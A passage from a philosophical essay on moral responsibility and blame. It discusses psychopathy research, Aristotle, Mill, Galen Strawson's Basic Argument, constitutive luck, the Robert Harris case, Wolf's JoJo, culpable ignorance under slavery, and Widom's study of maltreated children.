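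It is doubtful that the fire reveals a power Fred could have used to go to the wedding. The fire would get him out by giving him something worse to fear, but the wedding only gives him a reason to go. Similarly, a man who vaults a gate when a bull is chasing him may be unable to vault it to catch a bus. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also rejects the claim that reactivity is a single capacity. It argues from psychopathy that reactivity and receptivity each divide into at least two systems. If so, a person might be able to react to threats but not to other people's suffering.

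Addiction raises the same problem, but some people are to blame for becoming addicted. In those cases, Fischer and Ravizza trace responsibility back to earlier conduct. If the addict is not to blame for the addiction and the craving is irresistible, they think he is not responsible for taking the drug. They compare an addict who takes it because he knows resisting is futile to a sailor whose rudder has broken through no fault of his own. An addict whose craving is strong but resistible is responsible, though perhaps not very blameworthy.

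Whether an addict can resist a drug may depend on how long he has to resist it. If he would put his syringe away when a police officer walked by, he can evidently put off a dose. It doesn't follow that he can go a month without the drug, any more than someone who can hold her breath for a minute can hold it for an hour. So he may be responsible for taking a dose just before driving his children to school, because he could have waited, but not for failing to give up the drug.

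### When doing right is hard

Fred and the addict are easier to judge if blame comes in degrees. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, examines this everyday assumption and asks how degrees of blame relate to difficulty. An act can be difficult because it takes a lot of effort or because it requires a large sacrifice. Returning £40,000 to the bus driver would take the daughter only a few minutes but would be a large sacrifice. Staying patient with a screaming toddler requires no large sacrifice but can be exhausting. Both acts are possible, so "ought implies can" gives no reason to deny the duty. Difficulty can at most reduce someone's blame for failing.

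One explanation is that people who fail to do something easy usually care less than people who fail to do something hard. A seller who lies to avoid five minutes of explaining cares almost nothing about his customer. If he lies because his manager will sack him for telling the truth, he may care about the customer quite a lot. But difficulty is an unreliable sign of concern. Two colleagues may be equally upset to see someone bullied, though one is shy and finds it much harder to speak up.

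Sometimes an act is hard for someone because they lack concern for others. Bill finds it hard to put out his rubbish because he thinks only of himself. If every difficulty reduced blame, people would deserve less blame the more selfish they became. More plausibly, a difficulty reduces blame when it obstructs concern the person already has, as Fred's fear does when he longs to be at the wedding. The swindlers' daughter is probably less to blame if lying is such a habit that she has lied before she has thought about it, and she is sorry afterwards. If honesty is hard for her only because she doesn't mind customers losing their savings, the difficulty barely reduces her blame. Someone may object that she did not choose to be so callous, but that objection is about where her character came from, and it would apply even if she found honesty easy.

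### Psychopathy

Some people, such as psychopaths, may be unable to see the reasons for acting well. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and antisocial behaviour. Researchers often measure it with a checklist, the PCL-R, and in North America they traditionally count a score of 30 or more as psychopathic. Psychopaths act on complex reasons, as responsible people do, but on Nelkin's account they do not understand that another person's interests give them reasons even when serving those interests isn't useful to them (Talbert 2021). If Nelkin is right, psychopaths lack the receptivity to moral reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require for moral responsibility.

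Much of the evidence comes from a task that psychologists first used with children. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three agree that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but say that pulling hair is unacceptable even with the teacher's permission. They treat the rule against talking as conventional and the rule against pulling hair as moral. In 1995, James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". The psychopaths struggled to distinguish the two kinds of rule, and tended to say that *no* violation was acceptable, whoever permitted it.

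One interpretation is that psychopaths lack empathy, so they do not see suffering as a reason to avoid hurting people even when an authority allows it. But patients who hope for release have a motive to condemn everything. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this motive in a study of 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the participants that half the acts on a list were moral violations and half were conventional violations, so anyone who called them all moral violations would do badly. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did.

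This larger study seriously weakens the conclusion drawn from Blair's. But someone could sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people think, so it does not show that psychopaths grasp moral reasons. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a study that tried to separate people's own moral judgements from their knowledge of others' by asking some online participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both kinds of answer. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* adds that people can solve standard dilemmas by reasoning about abstract principles, without the feelings that normally accompany a moral judgement. Psychopathy may also be too mixed a condition to have a single effect. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, its four components had contrasting associations with moral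 decisions.

Levy and Talbert disagree about what would follow if psychopaths could not grasp moral reasons. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy calls the account based on Blair's task "highly controversial" and does not rely on it. He argues that even psychopaths who know the moral rules do not deserve full blame, because they do not fully understand what it is to harm a person. A psychopath who swindles the bus driver knows he is breaking a rule and that the driver will object. But if the psychopath has little sense of what it means to plan for a retirement and lose it, Levy thinks he cannot intend the harm an ordinary swindler intends.

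Talbert thinks that psychopaths can be blameworthy. In his example, a psychopath knows that his lie will ruin a bus driver but does not treat this as a reason against lying. For an attributionist, such disregard is enough to make resentment appropriate, whether or not the psychopath could have judged differently. Talbert objects that Nelkin's reasoning would make blame depend on "actual moral understanding", not only on the capacity for it. That would excuse ordinary wrongdoers who could understand what is wrong with their conduct but never do.

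Levy's argument is strong against the harshest kind of blame, since contempt for a person's hopes seems to require some understanding of those hopes. But the bus driver can resent the seller for much less than contempt. It is enough that the seller knew the driver would be hurt and went ahead, which a falling rock or a wolf could not do.

Even if the psychopath cannot be honest out of respect for the bus driver, he can be honest to stay out of prison. "Ought implies can" therefore does not release him from a duty to tell the truth, though it may release him from a duty to do so for the right reason. It is harder to say whether punishing him is fair. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, reports that many theorists think punishment is just only if the offender can appreciate moral reasons, though the American Model Penal Code excludes psychopathy from its definition of mental illness.

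### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

Courts and relatives often have to decide whether someone was unable or unwilling to do the right thing. A common test is to ask whether the person would have behaved well given a stronger incentive, such as a police officer standing nearby. If so, the person was not acting on an irresistible urge. If not, that does not prove the urge was irresistible, because a person can also be unmoved by incentives out of conviction, as Luther would have been if offered a bribe to recant.

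One way to judge whether a person is able to do something is to look at what happens when they try. A man with a phobia of water who goes to the pool every summer, gets as far as the steps and turns back in a panic has given good evidence that he is unable to go in. If Bill has never seriously tried, he has given no such evidence, and his "I can't" may be only a prediction about what he will choose. Luther didn't try and fail to recant either, since he had no wish to recant.

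Neither approach works well for someone who may not recognise the reasons at all. An interview like the one Fischer and Ravizza imagine is more useful here. One could ask a psychopath what would be wrong with cheating the bus driver if it were legal and nobody ever found out. If he can mention only the risk to himself, he may not recognise the driver's interests as a reason. If he gives the right answer, he may just have learned what people want to hear, so one would also have to check how he behaves when he has nothing to gain.

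The swindlers' daughter once stopped in the middle of a sales talk to a customer who sounded like her grandmother. Nobody threatened her, and she gave up a commission to spare the customer a loss, so this is better evidence that she could be honest than Fred's imagined fire is that he could go to a wedding. But the episode may show only that she loved her grandmother, if she would have stopped for nobody else. If she would also have stopped for a stranger who mentioned that the money was for his disabled son, it is hard to believe that she could not have been honest with the bus driver.

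## Must people have made their own character to deserve blame?

Even if the swindlers' daughter could have told the bus driver the truth, she can complain that her parents made her someone who lies easily, and that it is unfair to blame her for acting on a character she did not choose. Her complaint assumes that people deserve blame for what they do only if they are responsible for being the sort of people who do it. Some philosophers who accept this assumption think that adults have shaped their own characters enough to deserve blame, while others think that nobody ever could.

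### Aristotle on habit

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers the excuse that a careless man is not the kind of man who takes care. He answers that such people made themselves careless by living carelessly. People become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking, just as athletes get into condition by practising all the time. He thinks only a "thoroughly senseless person" could fail to know that repeated acts produce a matching character. So anyone who knowingly does the things that will make him unjust becomes unjust voluntarily.

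An unjust man may be unable to stop being unjust whenever he likes. Aristotle compares him to a man who fell ill because he disobeyed his doctors. He could once have stayed healthy, but he can't recover just by wishing to. Similarly, someone who has thrown a stone can't call it back, though he could have kept hold of it. Aristotle traces blame to an earlier choice, so his view fits the amended version of "blame implies can", which allows blame for an inability people brought on themselves. It also fits the self-taught liar, since he took up lying as an adult.

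The swindlers' daughter also became dishonest by lying, but she started at six, when her parents praised her for it. Earlier in the same work, Aristotle writes that the habits people form from their youth make "all the difference", and he agrees with Plato that children must be brought up to enjoy and dislike the right things. If so, by the time people are old enough to deserve blame for what they practise, others have already done much to shape what they enjoy practising.

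Aristotle discusses a related objection. Everyone pursues what seems good to them, and what seems good to them depends on their character, so perhaps nobody is responsible for pursuing the wrong things. He replies that if people are somehow responsible for their characters, they are also responsible for what seems good to them. If they are not, then virtue is no more voluntary than vice. Anyone who excuses the wicked on these grounds must therefore also give up credit for virtue, but some people may be willing to do that. Aristotle concludes that people are "somehow partly responsible" for their characters. He also says that people control only the beginning of a state of character, because its gradual growth is no more obvious than that of an illness, but the beginning is when the daughter had least control.

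### Owen and Mill

Robert Owen, who managed cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, argued in *A New View of Society* (1813–16) that a person's character is "always formed for him". He thought nobody can choose what to believe, because people believe whatever their predecessors and circumstances have impressed on their minds. He therefore thought it irrational to praise or blame anyone for "the prepossessions of early education". Owen was optimistic about shaping character. His school told children from the age of two to try to make their companions happy, and he claimed that governments could give any community any character, from the best to the worst.

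John Stuart Mill agreed that every human action has causes that determine it. But in *A System of Logic* (1843), he called it a "grand error" to infer that people cannot change their own characters. He argued that a person's character is formed by his circumstances, and that his own desire to mould it is one of them. Mill pointed out that neither the person himself nor his parents and teachers can change his character just by willing it. The daughter's parents made her a liar by doing things that had that effect, such as taking her along on their rounds. She could become honest the same way, perhaps by taking a job in which lying earns nothing.

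Mill then imagines a follower of Owen replying that the wish to change also comes from circumstances outside the person's control. "Most true", Mill answers. He thinks the wish usually comes from painful experience of the character one already has, or from some admiration or aspiration "accidentally aroused". But he insists that lacking the power to change is very different from not wanting to use it. Someone who wants to change may give up if she believes that her upbringing has fixed her character, and Mill wants to show her that it has not. In his *Autobiography*, he recalls that he himself felt like the helpless slave of his circumstances during a period of depression.

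This is a good answer to fatalism, but it does not answer the daughter's complaint. Suppose she has a sister with the same upbringing and power to change. At nineteen the sister is caught, spends a humiliating night in a police cell and resolves to reform. The daughter is never caught and never wishes to change. Mill can explain why they turned out differently, but his explanation gives no reason to think the daughter deserves to suffer for how she turned out.

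Mill also says that only a person of "confirmed virtue" is completely free. Smith (1980), in *The logic of J. S. Mill on freedom*, counts more than half a dozen kinds of freedom in Mill's chapter and finds the argument a chaotic mixture of insight and confusion. If complete freedom requires complete virtue, no one who does wrong is completely free, which is a problem for anyone who wants to blame them.

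### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson, Peter Strawson's son, asks the Owenite's question about every choice a person could make. His Basic Argument, which Galen Strawson (1994) sets out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, does not depend on determinism. In a slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
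2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could make that choice only if she already had some preferences or values to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for those preferences too, so she must have chosen them by means of still earlier ones.
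6. The same is true of the earlier ones, and so on without end, but nobody can complete an infinite series of choices.
7. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

The self-taught liar seems to have the best chance of meeting these requirements. Suppose that his history went like this:

| When | What he chose | What he chose it by |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the lie | To tell the bus driver that the money was guaranteed | He wanted the commission and no longer minded lying |
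| In his twenties | To practise lying | He cared more about sales than about his scruples |
| At sixteen | To make getting rich his main aim | He hated it when people looked down on him |
| At seven | To avoid the children who laughed at his shoes | He was easily ashamed |

He did not choose to be easily ashamed. If he had, we could ask what made him choose it. Nobody has made an infinite series of such choices, and tracing them back soon leads to a trait that came from heredity or early experience. Galen Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, sometimes a great deal, but whether they try and how well they succeed depend on what they were already like. If some of the changes are random, that doesn't make people responsible for their character, because they aren't responsible for random events either.

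Strawson defines "true" responsibility as the kind that would make it at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment or eternal bliss could be a just punishment or reward for what someone did. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, points out that Strawson's later work defines it less dramatically, as the kind that could make punishment fair even without any practical benefit. This is close to basic desert. Strawson concludes that if nobody is truly responsible, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour.

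Strawson reports that only two of his students rejected the Basic Argument in fifteen years. This shows how persuasive the argument is, at least when Strawson presents it, but not that it is sound. He also admits in an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, that he can't live with the conclusion from day to day. He attributes the difficulty to the experience of choosing. Someone who is about to spend her last ten pounds on a cake, and meets an Oxfam collector on the steps of the shop, will feel that what she does next is entirely up to her, even if she accepts the Basic Argument.

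### How far back must responsibility go?

Most critics reject the second step. Fischer and Randolph Clarke think it demands far more than people ordinarily require for responsibility. Fischer observes that everything anyone does depends on conditions outside their control, such as the sun continuing to shine. The seller is not responsible for the sunshine, but nobody thinks this excuses the lie. So people can be responsible for an act without being responsible for everything that made it possible.

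Strawson could reply that the sun shines on honest and dishonest sellers alike, whereas a seller's character explains why she lied when another seller would have told the truth. A critic then has to explain why an unchosen character undermines responsibility no more than sunlight does. The critic could answer that the daughter lied because she cared about money and not about the bus driver, and that these values gave her her own reasons for lying rather than acting on her from outside. This answer shows that the lie was hers, but it leaves open whether she can fairly be made to suffer for it, which is what Strawson doubts.

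People have conflicting intuitions about whether responsibility requires this endless chain of choices. Susan Hurley, whom Hartman quotes, asks why the chain's impossibility should then count against responsibility rather than against the idea that responsibility requires it. A standard that nothing could meet also seems a poor account of what people have in mind when they blame a swindler but not a six-year-old who reads a lie off a card.

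Some standards are impossible to meet, though. For centuries mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. When Ferdinand von Lindemann's work in 1882 showed that this was impossible, nobody concluded that mathematicians must have meant an easier problem. But mathematicians had no accepted solutions, whereas people can list many acts for which they think someone was responsible, and largely agree about them. So Hurley's question has some force against Strawson's claim about ordinary blame, but less against his claim about eternal torment, for which an impossibly high standard does not seem unreasonable.

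Strawson supports the second step mainly by saying that common sense accepts it. He mentions thinkers who believed that people meet the requirement, including Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that everyone chooses their own personality, and Kant, who held that people choose their character outside time. But people who have not studied philosophy might not agree that the bus driver must work out how the seller became greedy before he may resent her.

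### Self-forming choices and tracing

Robert Kane thinks that people do partly make themselves, and that this can begin without an earlier act of self-making. It begins with "self-forming actions", undetermined choices that people make when they are torn. For example, the self-taught liar, in his twenties, might hesitate over his first small lie because he wants both to make the sale and to stay honest. On Kane's account, he is trying to do each, and nothing determines which effort will succeed. Whichever does, he will have done something he was trying to do, for his own reasons, and the choice will help shape his later character. He can do this without having chosen the values that conflict.

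Galen Strawson asks why a person whose effort turns out well is not "merely lucky". A second man could have exactly the same past and thoughts as the liar up to the moment of choice, yet succeed in his effort to stay honest. Nothing about the two men before the choice would explain why only one of them lied. Kane replies that a man who strikes a glass table top, trying to break it, is responsible for breaking it if he succeeds, even if it was undetermined whether the blow would break the glass. This is right about the table, but that man was not trying equally hard to leave it intact, whereas the liar was also trying to stay honest. Kane gives good reason to say that the liar's choice was his own, but it is still hard to see why he should deserve punishment when the other man does not.

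Strawson adds that if responsibility requires indeterminism, nobody can know whether anyone is responsible, because nobody can show that determinism is false. He also reads Kane as accepting the second step of the Basic Argument. Hartman calls this reading "highly dubious", because Kane denies that every free act must derive its freedom from an earlier one.

Tracing does not require indeterminism, but it requires an earlier choice for which the person was responsible, and usually that she could have foreseen roughly where it would lead. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who at fifteen deliberately made himself more of a jerk because the jerks at school were popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees with needless rudeness. He seems blameworthy for this, yet at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen it. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini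 replied in 2009 that it was enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly as a result of becoming a jerk, even if he could not have foreseen these employees or this job.

This is plausible for a boy of fifteen who sets out to be a jerk, but not for a girl of six who learns to cry on cue. The daughter's first lies shaped her most, and she was too young to deserve blame for them. Anyone who applies tracing to her must look for a later choice, perhaps at seventeen, when she could see what she was becoming and carried on anyway. She may well be partly to blame for that. But she made that choice with the preferences her earlier years had given her, so Strawson will ask whether she is responsible for those. Tracing can explain how responsibility for one choice extends to its later effects, but not how anyone first became responsible.

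### Hume and Adams on blaming people for what they are like

David Hume thought that blame depends on a person having a lasting character, but he did not require people to have made that character themselves. *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, by Murray, O'Neill and colleagues, quotes a passage from the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) in which Hume argues that actions are "temporary and perishing". He says an action brings neither honour nor infamy unless it comes from something in the person's character and disposition. On this view, the daughter's settled dishonesty makes her a proper target of blame, however she acquired it.

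Hume and Kane disagree about the self-taught liar's first lie. For Kane, responsibility for character begins with such choices. For Hume, the man deserves blame for the lie only if it came from something lasting in him, and at that time he was mostly honest. A follower of Hume could say that the lie came from his greed, which was already part of his character. But if we can always find some trait behind an act, Hume's principle rules out blame for very few acts.

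Murray and colleagues tested how closely people's judgements match Hume's view. In one experiment, 151 participants read about Jim, who takes his roommate's ice cream or spoils a television show for him. The story made clear whether Jim did it on purpose. After rating how much blame he deserved, participants learned something about his character and could revise their rating on a scale from −3 (less blame) to 3 (more blame). On average, they raised it by 1.76 when Jim had a relevant vice, such as dishonesty, and lowered it by 0.52 when he had a relevant virtue. In another experiment, with 159 participants, traits unrelated to the offence, such as poor hygiene, made no detectable difference.

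So people blame someone more for an act that is typical of him, even when they don't know how he became that way. But a virtuous character reduced the blame only slightly, so participants do not seem to have shared Hume's view that an out-of-character act brings no infamy.

Robert Adams goes further than Hume in thinking that people can deserve blame even when they have done nothing. *Involuntary Sins* (1985) discusses attitudes such as unjustified anger, contempt and ingratitude. People usually can't get rid of these by deciding to, but Adams thinks others may still reproach them for having them. A man who realises that he has been ungrateful to his sister should be sorry for the ingratitude itself, not only for failing to work on his feelings. Adams also considers a graduate of the Hitler Youth who sincerely holds the beliefs he was taught. Adams says these beliefs are part of who he is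 morally and make him a fitting object of reproach, however he came by them.

If Adams is right, people can be blamed for more than failing in duties they could have fulfilled. "Ought implies can" may mean that the daughter has no duty to feel concern for the bus driver, but he can still think badly of her for feeling none. The example of ingratitude is convincing, because an apology for ingratitude that mentioned only a lack of effort would be insulting. But reproach is milder than punishment. The Hitler Youth graduate's beliefs give others reason to condemn his outlook, which is a judgement about attributability. We would need a further argument to show that he deserves to suffer for what his teachers did to him.

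### Constitutive luck

In *Moral Luck*, first published in 1976, Thomas Nagel described the luck people have in their inclinations, capacities and temperament, which philosophers call constitutive luck. Hartman illustrates it with two citizens who pass a beggar. Their different upbringings are the only reason one stops to help and the other walks by. People ordinarily give more praise to the citizen who helps. They also tend to accept that nobody should receive more praise or blame because of something outside their control. These judgements conflict, and Nagel considered this a paradox because he could not give up either.

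Hartman uses the conflict against Strawson. The second step of the Basic Argument gets its appeal from the idea that luck can't affect what people deserve. If common sense also includes the opposite idea, Strawson can't support the step by appealing to common sense alone. He needs to explain why only one of the two ideas is right. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the idea that luck can affect what people deserve may be a habit of thought that people would give up if they thought about it more, as Strawson's students apparently did.

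People's later choices might gradually make up for the luck they began with. Dennett suggested in *Elbow Room* (1984) that luck tends to average out in the long run, so a small initial advantage matters little, like a slightly better starting position in a marathon. Critics such as Neil Levy reply that advantages often build on each other. A patient child is easier to teach, gets more attention from her teachers and finds it easier to become more patient still.

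Levy's main argument in *Hard Luck* (2011) is that later choices cannot undo constitutive luck, because luck affects those choices too. Suppose that at nineteen the daughter sees a customer in tears and wonders whether to stop swindling people. If she is greedy enough to carry on without much struggle, her choice just expresses the character that luck gave her. If she is torn, the outcome may depend on something trivial, such as her mood or whether an honest friend happens to call that evening. Levy calls this present luck. He argues that, whichever way she decides, she has not taken control of her luck in a way that could make her responsible. Unlike the Basic Argument, this one doesn't require her to have created herself, only that luck not decide the choices that are supposed to make her character her own.

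Levy seems right that later choices do not cancel the luck people started with. Whether that luck removes blame depends on whether all luck does. Hartman thinks it does not, and that Strawson generalises from cases in which luck in someone's constitution obviously destroys responsibility. Some constitutive luck does not reduce responsibility, and some helps to make people responsible at all. For example, nobody chooses to be born with a brain that can learn a language and weigh reasons, but without one the daughter could not be to blame for anything. Having swindlers for parents may have left her able to weigh reasons but given her bad values, or it may have damaged her ability to see that a stranger's savings matter. She has a much better claim to be excused if it damaged that ability.

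## Does a bad upbringing excuse?

In real cases, it is hard to tell whether a bad childhood gave someone bad values or damaged their ability to see what matters. Philosophers often discuss this problem using the case of Robert Harris, a California murderer whom Gary Watson wrote about in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987).

### Robert Harris

In July 1978, Harris and his brother Daniel kidnapped two sixteen-year-old friends, Michael Baker and John Mayeski, to get a car for a bank robbery. Agule recounts what followed in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*. Harris promised not to hurt the boys and told them to walk away, then shot Mayeski in the back. He chased Baker into a bush, told him to "quit crying, and die like a man", and shot him four times. Afterwards he ate a hamburger the boys had bought and laughed at the idea of posing as a police officer to tell their parents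 about the deaths. California executed him in 1992, its first execution in 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Long Road Ends in the Gas Chamber*.

Harris's father suspected his wife of an affair and kicked her in the stomach while she was pregnant with Harris, and she gave birth early. The Seattle Times' *Man Facing Execution Was Born And Raised In Chamber Of Horrors* (1990) reports that the father sometimes loaded his rifle, told the children to run and went "hunting" for them. Harris's mother came to resent him and abandoned him when he was fourteen. He spent most of his early teenage years in youth detention and prison, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself. His sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the children, and he had cried at *Bambi* when a hunter shot the fawn's mother.

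Readers tend to feel outrage at the murders and then pity when they learn about the childhood. Watson called his own reaction ambivalence, sympathy for the child and antipathy towards the man. Wallace (2019), in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, quotes the thought "I too am a potential evildoer", which unsettled Watson.

Watson did not think Harris's childhood shows that he had to become a murderer. Holton explains in *Free Will XI* that the reader's thought is "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!" Holton wonders whether incompatibilists need the stronger thought, since they could say it is enough that the childhood caused the murders. But that reasoning would excuse everyone, because everybody's character has causes outside them. Pereboom accepts that conclusion and uses cases like Harris's to make it easier to believe.

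Our pity for Harris may be weak evidence of whether he was responsible. Agule argues that blame and sympathy can both be fitting responses to Harris, and that they conflict because they dispose people to treat him in different ways. On this view, a reader could feel torn even if Harris was fully responsible. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that we can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them, so a reader who cannot stay angry with Harris has not necessarily excused him. We may feel sorry for a swindler who breaks her hip the day after cheating someone, without thinking she deserves any less blame. But the broken hip played no part in her fraud, whereas Harris's childhood helps to explain his murders. We still need to know whether his childhood affected him in a way that excuses the murders.

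The evidence on this is incomplete. A psychiatrist testified that Harris had antisocial personality disorder, probably because of his mistreatment, and doctors later offered evidence of brain damage, head injuries and fetal alcohol syndrome. But Harris could plan a complicated crime, and his attempts to avoid capture suggest that he knew what other people would think of it. Michael McKenna argues that Harris must have understood other people's values in order to mock them.

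Watson worried that Peter Strawson's theory might exempt Harris for being too evil. If blame is a way of addressing someone, there seems to be no point in addressing a man who responds only with contempt. Wallace answers with the example of a boy who cheats at baseball and doesn't care when the other children complain. Eventually they give up making demands of him and stop letting him play, but they can still think he is to blame.

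### JoJo and the deep self view

Because nobody knows exactly what Harris was capable of, philosophers also use an invented case. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. As a boy, JoJo accompanies his father each day, takes him as a model and adopts his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he has no doubt that he does.

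JoJo is meant to be a counterexample to the deep self view. That view developed from a simpler one, on which people act freely if their own desires cause their actions. The simpler view implies that a kleptomaniac steals freely, since she steals because she wants to. Harry Frankfurt therefore considered people's desires about their desires. The kleptomaniac wants to take a scarf, but she may also want not to act on that desire. Watson's early version appealed instead to what people value. According to Faraci and Shoemaker's *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), Wolf takes such views to share two conditions: the person's will must govern the act, and the person's deep self must govern the will.

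JoJo meets both conditions. He does what he wants and wholeheartedly approves of wanting it. Yet Wolf thinks it is "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. If she is right, an act can express someone's deep self without the person being responsible for it.

Wolf rejects adding to the deep self view a requirement that people control what their deep selves are like, because the part of JoJo that assessed his values would itself be a product of his upbringing. She instead requires the deep self to be *sane*, a condition she adapts from the M'Naghten rule. Under this legal test, a sane person knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. JoJo understands what a torture chamber is but cannot see that using one is wrong.

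Philosophers now usually call the ability JoJo lacks "normative competence". This is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which Wolf and Nelkin require for responsibility. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton (2021), in *Blame Mitigation*, divide it into an intellectual part, the ability to tell right from wrong, and a volitional part, the ability to care about what is right and act on it. They give an example in which this theory is stricter than the deep-self theory. A generous man fails to help a stranger, against his own better judgement. His failure may not express his deep self, but he can be to blame because he was able to help.

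Sider points out in *Wolf on Freedom* that Wolf's theory treats good and bad upbringings differently. A girl whose kind parents taught her to respect people had no more say in her values than JoJo had in his, but on Wolf's theory only JoJo's upbringing removes responsibility. This difference seems less odd if responsibility depends on what one is now able to do, rather than on having controlled how one turned out. If two pupils had no say in who taught them arithmetic and only one learned it properly, only that one is at fault for adding up a bill wrongly.

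It is harder to believe that JoJo cannot see that torture is wrong. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students needed "considerable coaching" before they would excuse him, and did so reluctantly, only after their teachers stipulated that JoJo lived on an isolated island with no outside news. When the discussion returned to real people such as Uday Hussein, the son of Saddam Hussein, the students seemed to think these people were responsible. These are classroom anecdotes, but they suggest that people excuse JoJo only if they believe he had no way to learn better. This fits Wolf's theory, but it also means the theory may excuse few real tyrants.

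### Contempt that someone learned from a parent

Attributionists would blame JoJo even if he lacks normative competence, just as Talbert blames psychopaths. They base blame on the attitude to other people that an act shows, which philosophers, following Peter Strawson, call the quality of the agent's will. Scanlon holds that an act is blameworthy if it shows an attitude that impairs the relations other people can have with the agent. Angela Smith asks whether an attitude reflects the agent's own judgement about what matters, not how the agent came to have it.

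Suppose JoJo has a farmer tortured for failing to bow. JoJo knows that the farmer is in agony but judges that this matters less than the failure to bow. The farmer has reason to resent that judgement, and would still have reason to if he found out that JoJo had learned it from his father.

One might answer that blaming someone involves demanding respect from him, which is unfair if he cannot see why he should give it. Talbert replies that blame can be a protest. The farmer can use it to insist that nobody may treat him this way, whether or not JoJo can understand him.

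This is a good defence of the farmer's resentment, but it would take a further argument to show that JoJo deserves to suffer, as it would for Adams's graduate of the Hitler Youth.

### Ignorance in a slaveholding society

JoJo is imaginary, but many societies have taught children that some people may own others. Wolf says the American slaveowners of the 1850s were not fully sane in her sense, and so not fully responsible. Gideon Rosen defends a similar conclusion in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), using the example of an ancient Hittite lord who has never doubted that he is entitled to own slaves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

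1. Someone who does wrong because he does not know it is wrong is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. He is to blame for not knowing only if his ignorance results from something else for which he is to blame, such as refusing to hear a critic.
3. If he did not know that refusing was wrong, then he is to blame for refusing only if he is to blame for that ignorance too, and so on.
4. So his blame must begin with something he did while knowing it was wrong.

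The lord may never have knowingly done wrong. Rosen thinks only a moral genius in that society could have seen that slavery was wrong. Like Rosen, Zimmerman had argued in 1997 that people deserve blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. Since it is hard to be sure that anyone has, Rosen later concluded that we can rarely be confident that anybody deserves blame.

Attributionists reject the first step for moral ignorance. Someone misled by a mislabelled medicine bottle shows no disregard for the patient, so their ignorance is an excuse. But the lord knows that his slaves suffer and want to be free, and he thinks this gives him no reason to release them. If factual and moral ignorance excuse alike, as Rosen argues, a fanatic who has never had a doubt also seems to have a better excuse than someone who hesitates before doing the same thing, which is a serious objection to his argument.

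In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), Michele Moody-Adams objects to the assumption that a culture can make its members unable to recognise a wrong. She argues that members who fail to recognise it are often choosing not to know what they could and should know, which is called affected ignorance. Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that even in ancient Greece, some people thought slavery was unjust. In 1835, a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office. The mob may have feared a revolt, but anyone who burned the pamphlets unread also chose not to find out whether they were right.

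The children of those who burned the pamphlets had less choice about what they read. But many of them would later have heard a mother beg an owner not to sell her child, and would have understood what she was asking. Rosen could say that someone who sincerely saw nothing to investigate was not to blame for failing to investigate. This is fairly believable for the Hittite lord, but much less so for an American slaveowner in the 1850s, when Britain and the northern states had abolished slavery and Americans were arguing bitterly about it.

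### Did the wrongdoer have a fair opportunity?

Even people who could have known better may have found it much harder to learn better than others did. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), David Brink and Dana Nelkin argue that people are responsible for wrongdoing only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Such an opportunity requires both normative competence and what they call situational control, which threats can take away. H. L. A. Hart had defended a similar idea about criminal punishment.

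Suppose a young seller knows that cheating customers is wrong and can refrain, but her father beats her whenever she comes home without a sale. Her competence is intact, but her situation gives her much less opportunity to be honest. Once she moves out, she has more opportunity, even if her character has not changed.

Both competence and situational control come in degrees. Agule notes that a theory based on capacities can explain partial responsibility, so Harris's childhood might reduce his blame without removing it. A defender of this view then has to say how much opportunity is enough. If a fair opportunity meant an equal one, almost everyone would have some excuse, since almost everyone had a worse upbringing than somebody else. More plausibly, fairness requires some minimum, such as regular contact with people who took other people's interests seriously. But that minimum is hard to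 specify exactly, and Harris may well have fallen below it.

### What happens to maltreated children

These views would be easier to apply if we knew what such childhoods do to people. In *The Cycle of Violence* (1989), Cathy Widom studied 908 children who American courts had confirmed were abused or neglected between 1967 and 1971. She compared their arrest records with those of 667 other children, matched on characteristics including sex, age and race. By 1988, 26% of the maltreated children had been arrested as juveniles, against 17% of the others. The figures were 29% and 21% for adult arrests, and 11% and 8% for violent crime arrests.

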